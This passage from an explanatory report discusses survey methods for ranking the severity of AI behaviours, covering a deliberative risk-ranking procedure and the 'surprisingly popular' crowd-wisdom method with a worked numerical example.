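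The companion paper, *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001), tested the procedure on 218 risk managers, who ranked health and safety risks at an imaginary school. Their direct rankings were reasonably consistent with the rankings calculated from their attribute weights. Different groups ranked the risks similarly even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered, and participants were mostly satisfied with the process. Consistency and agreement were lower for a set of risks chosen for their high variance.

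These results are encouraging, but risk managers are not lay people, and consistency with one's own weights doesn't show that a ranking is correct. The summaries for AI behaviours would also contain much less reliable numbers than those for school buses. A confident talker can sway a small group, so it is important to keep the rankings people made before the discussion. The process also takes hours per person, while a pairwise survey takes minutes. A reasonable compromise is to run the survey on the full list and hold discussions only about the few behaviours on which lay people and experts differ most.

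### "Surprisingly popular" answers

*A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a cheaper method for finding the informed people within a crowd. Each person answers a question and predicts what share of other people will give each answer. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if only a minority gave it.

Suppose the question is whether a system that fails hacking tests is more likely to lead to a theft than one that replies in the wrong language. Seventy per cent of raters say no, and they expect 95 per cent of people to agree with them. The 30 per cent who say yes know what the tests are for, but they also know that most people don't, so they expect 80 per cent to say no. The average prediction for "no" is

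0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 80% = 90.5%

Seventy per cent answered "no", which was less than predicted, and 30 per cent answered "yes", when the prediction was 9.5 per cent. The method picks "yes" because it was more popular than predicted.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers, including US state capitals, general knowledge and whether skin lesions were malignant. It made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. The method works only if some people know the answer and realise that others don't, so it can't help if nobody in the crowd understands the behaviour. Raters must also make a second, harder judgement about each pair, so the method suits a handful of disputed pairs better than all 276.

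The bigger problem for a severity ranking is that the method assumes a correct answer exists. Suppose that 30 per cent of raters think a loss of privacy is worse than a loss of money, and that both groups make the same predictions as in the hacking example. The arithmetic would be identical, so the method would rank the loss of privacy as worse, even though the minority has no extra knowledge. Researchers should therefore use the method only for factual questions, such as which behaviour more often leads to a theft, and use an ordinary vote to compare the harms.
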